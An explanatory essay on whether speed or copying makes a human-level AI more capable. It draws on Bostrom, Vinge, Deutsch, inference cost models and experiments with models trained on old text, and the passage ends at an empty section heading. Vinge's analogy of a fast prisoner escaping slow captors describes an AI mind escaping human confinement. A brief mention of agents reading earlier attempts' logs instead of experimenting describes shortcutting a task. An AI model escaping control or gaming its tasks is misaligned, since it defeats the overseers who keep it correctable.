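# Does running a human-level AI faster, or in many copies, make it more capable or only more productive?

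## What it means to run a mind faster or to copy it

A human-level model is an AI system that does most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. Its operator can run it on faster hardware, so that it thinks more quickly than any person, or run thousands of copies at once. Neither changes the model itself. People who study AI disagree about whether speed or copies make it more capable. Some think they would only let it get through more work of the kind people already do. Others think that enough speed or enough copies would let it solve problems that one copy at ordinary speed could not.

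In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define a human-level system as one that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman on many of them, since current models already are. Other writers use "human-level" to mean the level of a top expert. The definition matters because ten thousand copies of a leading mathematician would be a very different workforce from ten thousand copies of a typical person.

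Today's candidates for human-level AI are language models, large neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers usually set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each error. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a test or judge scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model of that name to work on both stages. An imitative model is one whose abilities come mainly from predicting what people wrote or did. It is debatable how well this describes a model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning.

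A copy is a running instance of a model, and all copies of a model use the same weights. An agent is a copy that acts over many steps with tools. For example, it might write some code, run it, look at the result and then pick the next step. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can also duplicate a program's memory, so after one agent has spent a week learning about a problem, the operator can create a thousand agents that all have what it learned.

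### Three meanings of "qualitatively different"

Suppose running a model a hundred times faster lets it solve a problem it had always failed to solve. Whether the model has gained a new ability depends on how we define "ability".

A system's reach in practice is what it can solve with the time and money available. By that standard, running a system faster makes it more capable when a problem has a deadline. A forecaster who needs three days to work out tomorrow's weather will finish too late. Running a hundred times faster, the same forecaster would finish in under an hour, using the same method.

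Reach in principle is what a system could solve given unlimited time and copies. Speed cannot extend it, because a slow copy goes through the same steps as a fast one and reaches the same answer later, provided that nothing interrupts it and the problem can still be solved by then. Much the same is true of adding copies, since one copy with good notes could do the work of a thousand in turn. But reach in principle is a generous standard. Nobody would call a program that types random letters a mathematician, yet it will eventually type a proof of any provable theorem. If someone attaches a verifier (a test or judge that tells right answers from wrong ones, here a proof checker), the program will also stop once it has typed the proof, though this would take far longer than the age of the universe.

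The remaining meaning of "more capable" is that the model can form a concept that appears nowhere in its training data. This ability is distinct from both kinds of reach. For example, a thousand copies might solve a famous problem in a week by combining known techniques, without forming any new concept. Running the model faster or in more copies helps it form new concepts only if they come from long work and many attempts, and not if they depend on something the model lacks.

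### Bostrom's forms of superintelligence

The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which classifies minds beyond the human level by how they exceed it. Chen (2023) reproduces the definitions in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares this qualitative difference to the gap between people and other animals.

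Bostrom's example of a faster mind is a whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of one human brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. That figure is roughly right. Eight hours at a millionfold speed is eight million hours of thought, which equals a little over 900 years of thinking without sleep, or 4,000 working years of 2,000 hours each.

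Speeding up a mind doesn't speed up the world around it, so the mind has much more time to think but gets very little new information in that time. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a mind running 10,000 times faster and watching a friend's dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. A fall from table height takes about 0.4 seconds, so it would seem to last closer to an hour.

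A collective does best on problems that split into parts its members can work on at once, with answers that can be checked separately. It improves with more members or better organisation. The guide argues that a comparable speed intelligence could generally do anything a collective can, at least as well, because it need not divide the task, loses less to communication, and finishes any single item sooner. Someone who thinks ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Groups do bring together different knowledge and approaches, but according to the guide, one fast mind could try varied approaches in succession. Copies of one AI model have less of this diversity than a human group, because they share their weights and so tend to share their blind spots.

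The effect of adding more human researchers is hard to interpret. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances from four different lists and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists grew. That participant blamed the organisation of science, because a field can absorb only so many results. Others answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One, who worked on graphene, recalled that the first prize-winning experiment was fairly simple and that within a few years a publishable one was "insanely hard". Both explanations fit the counts, so we cannot tell from them what a million extra researchers would achieve.

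Bostrom also separates direct from indirect reach. Direct reach covers the tasks a system is suited to as it stands, and it differs between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Indirect reach adds whatever the system could do by first building something better. Bostrom considers the three forms equal in indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. A fast human-level mind might use its 900 years to design a mind that is better in kind. This assumes that the starting mind can do such research at all, and Vernor Vinge's thought experiment about a dog with a very fast brain bears on that assumption.

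Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by its results. To qualify, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Millions of instances working together may count as one system, so a collective could be superintelligent even if no copy in it were smarter than a person.

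### Trading speed against number

Running a model faster and running more copies of it use the same chips. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. That reading takes as long for one request as for a hundred, so operators group requests into batches. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) explains that each pass through the model gives every request in the batch one new token, so total output per second equals the batch size divided by the seconds per pass. Bigger batches keep the chip busier but make each pass longer. *SLIM* (2026) reports that, on four small open models, total output at first rose almost in proportion to the number of requests, then flattened well before the chip ran out of memory, while response times kept rising.

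Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out the limits. For a single chip and short texts,

$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $p$ the bytes per weight, $B$ the rate at which the chip reads memory, $b$ the batch size and $C$ the chip's arithmetic operations per second. The left-hand term is the time to read the weights and the right-hand term the time to do the sums. The two are equal at a batch of $pC/2B$. A smaller batch leaves arithmetic capacity idle, and a larger one slows every request without making tokens cheaper.

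To run a model faster, an operator splits it across several chips, each of which reads only its share of the weights. The chips must exchange results several times in every layer, and these exchanges take longer as more chips are added. Erdil's simplified version of the calculation gives Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, a top speed of 966 tokens per second on Nvidia's H100 chips, reached with eleven chips.

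According to the same equations and the H100's published specifications, eleven chips working separately can run about 3,200 copies of the model at about 210 tokens per second each. If the chips are joined together, they can run about 300 copies at 966 tokens per second each. Joining them therefore makes each copy more than four times as fast but cuts total output by more than half. The loss is larger in real systems, because the simplified equations assume that the network between the chips can carry unlimited data.

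Beyond the best number of chips, adding more makes each token slower, however much a customer is willing to pay. Earlier theory had suggested that operators could quadruple speed for every halving of efficiency by using eight times the chips, but Erdil shows that delays between chips limit this. Larger models have lower maximum speeds. The same calculation gives a maximum of 234 tokens per second for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 and 56 for GPT-4, based on outsiders' description of its design. As a rule of thumb, the shortest possible time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights. So making a model smarter by making it bigger lowers its maximum speed as well as the number of copies a developer can run.

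Cheaper computing eases all of this. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion now would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

### How fast current models run

Leading models write roughly 50 tokens per second in their ordinary mode. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured GPT-6 Astra at 54, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Fast mode* raises output up to 2.5 times, which would put Opus 5 near 130, and OpenAI's *Fast mode* advertises the same factor. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, 14 times its standard speed. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) gives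 up to eight times the standard speed for Astra on Nvidia chips, or about 430 tokens per second.

These products come close to a controlled experiment, because only the speed changes. Anthropic says its fast mode is the same model with unchanged intelligence and capabilities, and Cerebras (2026) says its version of Sol keeps the original weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings. Both companies are describing their own products, but a customer could check their claims by giving the fast and standard versions the same test.

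Speed has also become cheaper. When Anthropic launched fast mode in February 2026, Willison (2026) noted that it cost six times the normal price. By November, the company was charging twice the normal price for the same 2.5-fold speedup, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* price list, a million output tokens cost $50, or $25 for customers who can wait and $100 in fast mode. Customers who wait therefore get four times as much output for the same money as those who use fast mode.

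Converting tokens per second into "times human speed" gives only a rough figure. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 54 tokens per second is about 2,400 words a minute, around 16 times the pace of ordinary speech. But people do not think at the speed they talk. A model may use thousands of tokens on a step that a person grasps at a glance, then draft in a minute a report that would take the person a day. Token rates can also mislead when comparing two models. Sol's standard speed works out to about 54 tokens per second, the same as Astra's, yet in OpenAI's simulations of computer-use tasks, Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol roughly 75. OpenAI trained Astra to finish its work with fewer tokens and fewer retries.

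People can also mistake speed for ability. *Gemini 4 Neon shows how speed skews arena scores* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers. An analysis of the votes found that a model's speed affected them nearly as much as its capability did, largely because people often voted before the answers were finished. A comparison of fast and slow models therefore has to score the finished work.

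### Serial work and waiting

How much a job gains from extra copies depends on how its steps hang together. Parallel work consists of steps that different copies can do at the same time. Serial work consists of steps that must wait for earlier ones. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, states the consequence. If a fraction $s$ of a job is serial, then $n$ copies speed up the whole job by a factor of

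$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

If a job would take one copy 100 hours, 5 of them serial, ten copies can finish it in 14.5 hours and a hundred in just under 6. Ten thousand copies need slightly more than 5 hours, and no number of copies can make the job more than 20 times faster. Research seldom divides so neatly into serial and parallel parts, so economists often summarise the effect of headcount on research speed in a single number, the parallelisation exponent.

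Faster thinking shortens the serial steps too. If the same job were all thinking, a hundred copies at ten times the speed would finish it in about 36 minutes. If 2 of the 5 serial hours are spent waiting for a laboratory instrument, those copies need 2.4 hours, and no combination of speed and number of copies can bring the total below 2 hours.

It is not always obvious beforehand whether a delay comes from the model's thinking or from waiting on something else. Researchers at OpenAI used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and OpenAI reports that with Ultrafast they are beginning to fit several rounds into one working day. It seems that much of the overnight wait was spent generating the model's own output. In another case, OpenAI's engineers used Astra to trace slow coding sessions in a test environment to the way the software allocated memory.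 Switching to a different allocator cut the delay per turn by a factor of 25. A faster model would not have reduced that delay.

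## Whether a dog's mind run at high speed would reach human insight

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that people could not safely confine such a mind while using its answers. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own homes by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. In a year, the captors would get through as much thought as the prisoner does in about 32 seconds. Vinge had little doubt that after some years the prisoner would work out how to escape.

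Vinge called a mind that is equal to a human one but faster weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would be something more than a higher clock speed. He found it hard to say what, so he offered the comparison of a dog made to think enormously fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly expected the answer to be no. At a millionfold speed, those thousand years would take just under nine hours. The weak and strong kinds correspond roughly to Bostrom's speed and quality superintelligence.

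Vinge also guessed that a fast human mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at a millionfold speed is more than 57,000 years. He also suggested that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. At that speed, 3,000 years pass in about 26 hours, so the fast human might do a great deal of original work on the first day and little afterwards. This is untested, because nobody has lived that long. An operator could perhaps avoid the problem in an AI system by starting a fresh copy and giving it the old one's notes.

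### The argument in steps

The dog shows something about people only if several further assumptions hold. The argument runs as follows:

1. Running a mind faster changes when it has its thoughts, but not which thoughts it can have.
2. Dogs do not reach human insight in an ordinary lifetime, and a longer life would not help.
3. So a dog's mind would not reach human insight at any speed.
4. Some possible minds stand to people as people stand to dogs.
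5. So a person's mind would not reach the insights of those minds at any speed.

The first step is close to true by definition. No one has observed the second, since no dog has lived for a thousand years, but there is good reason to believe it. Dogs keep no records and cannot explain what they have learned, so a fast dog could build only on its own memory, and it would probably understand little more after a thousand years than after ten.

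Unlike dogs, people have reached ideas that none of their ancestors had, given more time and more people to work on them. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, and in that time people have gone from stone tools to spacecraft. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the recent growth in human ability to accumulated knowledge and tools, because genes change too slowly to explain it. A fast human who kept good notes might get the same benefit. This weakens the analogy between dogs and people, although there could still be ideas that no amount of note-keeping would lead to.

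Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step, which Vinge supports with a comparison to evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, he writes, whereas people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations faster still would, he argues, be as far from us as we are from the lower animals. But this is an argument about speed. If people surpass natural selection mainly by being quicker, a large enough difference in speed can look like a difference in kind, which the dog example was meant to rule out.

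Brent Allsop (1998) raised a related objection on the Extropians mailing list, where many of the early arguments about superintelligence took place. Bostrom (1998) had written in *FAQ*, a draft answer for a list of frequently asked questions, that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. Allsop replied that the molecules on the early Earth were less intelligent than a dog, yet they eventually produced both dogs and people.

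Allsop's example differs from Vinge's because evolution kept changing the design of brains. Brains varied, and animals whose brains worked better left more descendants. Speeding up a single dog doesn't change its brain's design, but speeding up a breeding population might eventually produce something that is no longer a dog. Vinge's thought experiment therefore applies to a model whose weights stay fixed, and much less to a company that runs a million copies, keeps their best work and trains the next model on it.

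### Twenty poodles and a genius program

A year before Allsop's message, Bostrom (1997) tried to show in *Genius dogs* that dogs could do the work of a genius. He started from the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following simple rules. According to Church's thesis, it can carry out any calculation that can be done by a mechanical procedure. A patient person with enough scrap paper can do the same, and Bostrom thought dogs could too.

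In his recipe, trainers teach twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, then upload their brains to a vast computer. The virtual dogs run back and forth along a tape, carrying out the instructions written on it. Dogs get bored and make mistakes, but not all at once, so the majority's answer counts and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. If the tape holds a program for a genius, the dogs together perform "amazing feats of genius".

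Several people replied under the title *Re: Genius dogs*. Hal Finney (1997) pointed out that the superintelligence would be the program the dogs were running, not the dogs themselves. He added that Bostrom had assumed someone could supply this program, when writing it was the hard part. Bostrom (1997) agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent and called his own message "rather silly". Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) thought that a faster brain is more intelligent if intelligence means the number of calculations per second, but not if it means smartness.

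Anders Sandberg (1997) similarly distinguished qualitative intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He argued that speed raises only the quantitative kind, so an uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia.

Running a dog's mind faster seems unlikely to give it human insight, but extra time can improve people's thinking. Someone who has a year to work on a design will usually produce a better one than someone who has an hour. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on the theory of intelligence, observes that speeding up an agent is equivalent to slowing down its surroundings. The agent has more time to reason before each decision, so it makes more intelligent decisions. Speeding up the surroundings has the opposite effect, because the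 agent gets more information but has less time to think about it. Hutter concludes that it is hard to separate speed clearly from intelligence. How much extra time improves the answers depends on the mind.

Finney suspected that the limit might exist between people as well as between people and dogs. In an earlier debate he had argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long and hard they thought. As a test, he proposed giving an average person unlimited time on the hardest puzzles from the entrance tests of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, though he admitted that cheating might be hard to prevent. If Finney was right, no speed-up would turn an AI at the level of a typical person into one at the level of a top expert, so what a faster "human-level" AI could do would depend on which level the term means.

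Bostrom replied that a person of normal intelligence might get around the limit by programming a superintelligence. If they knew the basics of programming and had an arbitrarily powerful computer, he suggested, they might need less than a week of teaching to do it. The necessary algorithm might be short enough to fit on the back of an envelope, though hopelessly inefficient. The person would get results through what they built instead of through brilliant thinking of their own, which is the indirect reach that Bostrom later described in his book. A dog could not do this unless somebody trained it and gave it the program.

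### Deutsch's threshold

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the fourth step of the argument. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand.

He reasons from other cases of universality. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, but ten digits and the rule that a digit's place sets its value are enough to write every whole number. Similarly, a general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. A newer machine may be faster or larger, but it can't do any new kinds of calculation.

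Deutsch thinks that minds made this jump when they became able to create explanations, by guessing how things work and then criticising the guesses. In his view, another mind could outdo a person only in speed and memory, and people can add both with tools. He argues that believing in truths that other minds can grasp but people never could amounts to believing that part of the world is inexplicable, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

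The economist Robin Hanson made a similar objection to Vinge in 1998. Vinge had compared a person trying to understand superhuman minds to a goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all. People have general language, so they can at least slowly follow an account of something more complex than themselves. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this, though he still intuitively disagreed.

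Vinge's claim about dogs and Deutsch's claim about people can both be true. If dogs are below the threshold and people are above it, the first three steps hold and the fourth fails. No amount of time would then give a dog human insight, though enough time would let a person understand anything that any mind could.

Bostrom's poodles are a problem for one part of Deutsch's reasoning, however. Their kennel is also a universal computer, so if being able to carry out any calculation were enough for understanding, the poodles would understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch therefore needs a second claim, that the ability to create explanations is itself universal and that people have it without limit. The history of science is some evidence for this, since people have kept explaining things that once seemed inexplicable. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a mind with a blind spot might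 never think of the questions it could not answer.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter considers the possibility that intelligence has an upper bound, as it does in chess, where nothing can beat perfect play. Minds at the bound could then differ only in speed and in the information available to them. Deutsch similarly thinks that only speed and memory matter once minds reach a certain level, but he thinks people have already reached it, whereas Hutter's bound could be far above us.

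Deutsch would probably reply to Finney that an average person who fails to discover relativity lacks the interest or the background knowledge, not some faculty that Einstein had. He holds that learning an idea takes the same creative guessing as inventing it, so anyone who can learn relativity has the faculty needed to discover it. But a discoverer has to rule out wrong guesses without a teacher's help, so someone with the same faculty as Einstein could still be an enormous amount of searching away from discovering relativity.

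Today's language models may be above or below the threshold. The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that models trained on human concepts cannot form new ones, which would mean they are still below it.

### When a million times faster is only 20 parcels more

Even if Deutsch is right about what minds can reach in principle, he doesn't show how long they would take to reach it. For some problems, extra speed helps very little.

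Suppose a dispatcher has a pile of parcels and wants to know whether some of them together weigh exactly one tonne. The crudest method is to try every combination. Each parcel is either in or out, so $n$ parcels give $2^n$ combinations, and every additional parcel doubles the work. A computer that tries a billion combinations per second can handle 54 parcels within a year, and one that runs a million times faster can handle 74 in the same time.

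The gain is so small because a million is slightly less than $2^{20}$, and a speed-up by a factor of $S$ adds only about $\log_2 S$ parcels. A million computers at the original speed, each trying a different share of the combinations, would also handle 74 parcels, and a million computers that were each a million times faster would handle 94.

A better method helps far more than a faster computer. The dispatcher can divide the 74 parcels into two groups of 37, work out every possible total for each group, sort the two lists, and look for a total from each that together make a tonne. Each list has about 137 billion entries. The original slow computer can produce both lists in under five minutes, though it needs more time to sort them and about two terabytes to store them. With the crude method, it would need more than half a million years.

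Genewein and colleagues make the same point about intelligence in general. Even if intelligence is a form of search, more computing doesn't necessarily produce more intelligence, because brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic problem. Progress has come from searching better, for instance by learning which options to ignore or by estimating how good a position is without exploring everything that follows from it. They also mention AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfect learner that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, which no computer can run. Programs that approximate AIXI are guaranteed to improve with more computing, but the brute-force versions need so much more for each improvement that they are of little practical use. Bostrom's algorithm on the back of an envelope would presumably also need too much computing to be practical.

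How much better the methods can get is an open question. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in computer science, holds that for certain logic puzzles, the time even the best method needs multiplies with each added variable. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations that AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI produced in 2026. If these are right, clever methods can solve such puzzles faster than most computer scientists believed possible.

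Speed is still useful, because a fast mind can look for a better method instead of relying on brute force. A person who thinks a million times faster would probably think of dividing the parcels into two groups sooner, while a fast dog would go on sniffing them. Much of the value of speed therefore depends on whether the mind can improve its own methods.

### Millions of human-level systems

Genewein and colleagues ask what would happen if individual AI systems stopped improving at about the human level while computing kept getting cheaper. Operators could then run millions or billions of copies, each much faster than a person. They write that it "seems hard to argue" that this would not amount to superintelligence, even though no single copy would be a genius.

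The paper's standard for superintelligence, set out earlier, is beating tens of thousands of coordinated experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010. Without the 2010 limit, the experts could count as superintelligent themselves by building a superintelligence and having it do the task. The group is roughly the size of a whole research field or a large corporation. The paper also considers a stricter test, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes no difference to the results. It favors the first definition, partly because people would still be needed to decide which results are worth having.

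The copies would do far more thinking than the experts. If there are 30,000 experts, they do 300,000 years of work over the decade. A million copies at ten times human speed would do 10 million years of thinking in one year, more than thirty times as much in a tenth of the time.

But a million dogs at the same speed would also do 10 million years of thinking in a year, and they would not beat the experts at anything that takes expertise. More thinking helps only if the individual minds are good enough for the problem. To work on a problem in pure mathematics, copies at the level of the median person would first have to become experts, though that may be easier for them than for people, since only one copy would need to learn. The authors say that a system that matched human experts across a broad range of tasks would already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their two definitions.

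The claim rests on what seems plausible, and Genewein and colleagues recognise that it leaves much open. They note that today's models stop improving fairly soon when given more computing time for a question. They are most uncertain about which tasks large groups can handle, which could be a fairly narrow set or most of research and development.

### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

If fast minds can design faster computers, their speed might feed on itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a speed explosion and traces the idea to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In Yudkowsky's version from 1996, computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own time. Once the designers are AI systems running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The total is

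$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years},$$

so speed would grow without limit before the end of the fourth year, if physics allowed it. The designers themselves would notice nothing unusual, since every doubling would still take them two years of work.

In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines designs a smarter one. Chalmers holds that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could each happen without the other. He treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities, so a mind that only gets faster does not count as more intelligent. His standard for superintelligence also requires much more of an individual mind than the standard in *From AGI to ASI*. The mind must be at least as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

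Chalmers gives an example in which a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion happen together. If each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, then after twenty generations the machines are about a million times faster and nearly seven times as intelligent, on whatever scale measures intelligence. But he also considers diminishing returns, where a gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains add up to about 21%, however many generations follow, so if speed kept doubling, the result would be an enormously fast mind only slightly smarter than the first one.

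Chalmers argues that emulating a human brain more accurately does not, beyond a certain point, make it smarter, so emulation alone would not lead to greater-than-human intelligence. But emulated researchers running on fast hardware or in large clusters might find another route to it much sooner than ordinary people would. This is a reason to take weak superhumanity seriously even if Vinge was right to doubt that a dog's mind run at high speed would reach human insight, because people can already do some of the research that building better minds requires.

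The four-year limit depends on each generation taking half as long as the one before, and factories and experiments may not speed up that much. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that if the time per generation cannot shrink towards zero, growth may be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any date. For example, if a new chip takes at least three months to make, speed can double at most four times a year, which is a sixteenfold increase. The paper also argues that measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether growth would become infinite by some date, and that AI research could become dangerously fast even if growth stays finite.

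## Whether an imitative model could have found general relativity

People can do research on building better minds partly because they can think of things that nobody has taught them. It is less clear that a language model can, since it learned most of its concepts from text that people wrote. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"), describes a test that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in February 2026. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. In Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis says that a system able to do this would be artificial general intelligence. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he also thinks that solving an existing conjecture is not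 enough, because a new Einstein would have to come up with groundbreaking ones.

The scientific literature of 1911 already contained much of what Einstein used to develop general relativity. Special relativity was six years old. Einstein had realised in 1907 that a person in free fall feels no gravity, and in 1911 he calculated how much the sun should bend passing starlight, though his answer was half the correct value. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades earlier. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts. Nobody had proposed that gravity is a curvature of space and time, or written equations linking that curvature to matter.

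If a model got from there to the equations of 1915 without help, that would refute the claim that language models can only repeat what people have already thought. Mercury's orbit would also provide a verifier that needs no later knowledge. General relativity gives the 43 arcseconds without any adjustable number, while a rival theory that Gunnar Nordström published in 1913 gets the direction of the effect wrong. A thousand copies of the model could therefore propose theories and throw out those that get Mercury's orbit wrong.

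A failure would be harder to interpret, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity. A model could fail the test and still be as good as a typical expert. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers the possibility that AI systems rediscover old theories but find no new ones of the same importance. Even capable systems might get this result, because physics may have run out of simple theories that experiments can test.

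### Leaked knowledge and helpful prompts

The easiest way to run the test would be to tell a current model to forget everything after 1911, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

Disguising the problem does not work well either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion weights on five pairs of competing theories, three from the history of science and two invented, asking which theory in each pair reinterpreted the evidence. One pair set Einstein's relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's older aether theory. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the names left in, but only 48% with neutral labels, about what guessing would achieve. This drop suggests that it had mostly been remembering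 which theory turned out to be right. But the model still got relativity right in all twelve disguised trials, because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

The alternative is to train a new model only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They filtered out documents that seemed anachronistic, but talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Some of this information came from misdated files, and some from introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books. A single reprint of a nineteenth-century physics lecture with a modern preface could reveal the idea of curved space and time.

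Even scanning the books can cause leaks, because modern scanning software uses AI models that misread fewer words than older software but sometimes insert modern facts. Levine and colleagues used older software, which leaves so many errors that a model trained on its raw output learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on hand-transcribed text. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%.

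Teaching the model to answer questions is another risk, because developers normally use modern conversations or modern AI judges for this. Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's answers, and a smaller version of talkie wrote in "listicles" afterwards. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights. Its training answers were drawn from documents written before 1913 and used only words from the source passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". They still used a modern model to write some of the questions.

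The experimenter can also give the answer away in the prompt. Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, gave his old-text model a thought experiment about a person in a closed lift who cannot tell whether it is standing on the Earth or accelerating through space. Einstein took years to work out what followed from this, and anyone who picks it as a prompt already knows that it matters. Picking the best answer afterwards has a similar effect, because a researcher who reads a thousand answers and keeps the one closest to general relativity supplies part of the insight.

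*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests testing models in artificial worlds whose hidden laws they cannot have read about. Information about these laws can also leak to the models. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, found in its early runs that agents sometimes looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules from new experiments.

### What models trained on old text can do

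Hla has probably come closest to running the test. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, which also predates special relativity. He then described to it phenomena that physicists could already observe, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and looked for signs of quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity in its answers. Zhang reports that the model once suggested that the light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is not far from Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets of energy.

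The model did not develop this idea, and in most cases it failed. Zhang writes that it usually imitated the way old texts discuss physics without grasping how the phenomena were connected. The remark about pulses might also be less original than it looks, because Newton thought that light consists of particles, and the nineteenth-century books in the model's training data probably mentioned his theory.

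These failures are weak evidence about imitation in general, because models trained on old text do poorly even on much easier tasks. Luo and colleagues tested several on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing would score about 25%. GPT-1900, which appears to be Hla's model, scored 23.9%. TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, about the same as a version of GPT-2 from 2019, and talkie scored 35.6%. A modern model less than a third of talkie's size scored 51.6%. Part of the gap may come from questions about things that nobody knew in 1930. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with an otherwise identical model trained on the modern web, and removing such questions from their own tests roughly halved the difference between the two models.

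Old text is also scarce, and much of what survives would be little help with physics. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens, nearly 98% of them from one collection of digitised library books. Scientific papers from the Royal Society made up only 0.13%. Both their dataset and talkie's are mainly in English, whereas Einstein published in German.

Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A cutoff in 1911 instead of 1930 would leave less text. Even a perfectly clean 1911 model would probably be far weaker than 2026 models, unless developers found a way for it to learn much more from the same text.

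A smaller experiment with old-text models makes a fairer comparison. Levine and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they learned from old text or the modern web, then asked them to write short programs in Python, a language first released in 1991. Each prompt included a few example programs, and each model had a hundred attempts at every problem. The old-text models did much worse, though they improved slowly with size. Their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, the model was shown a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, in a setting that no book from 1930 describes, but it is still very far from inventing programming.

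### The argument that imitation limits insight

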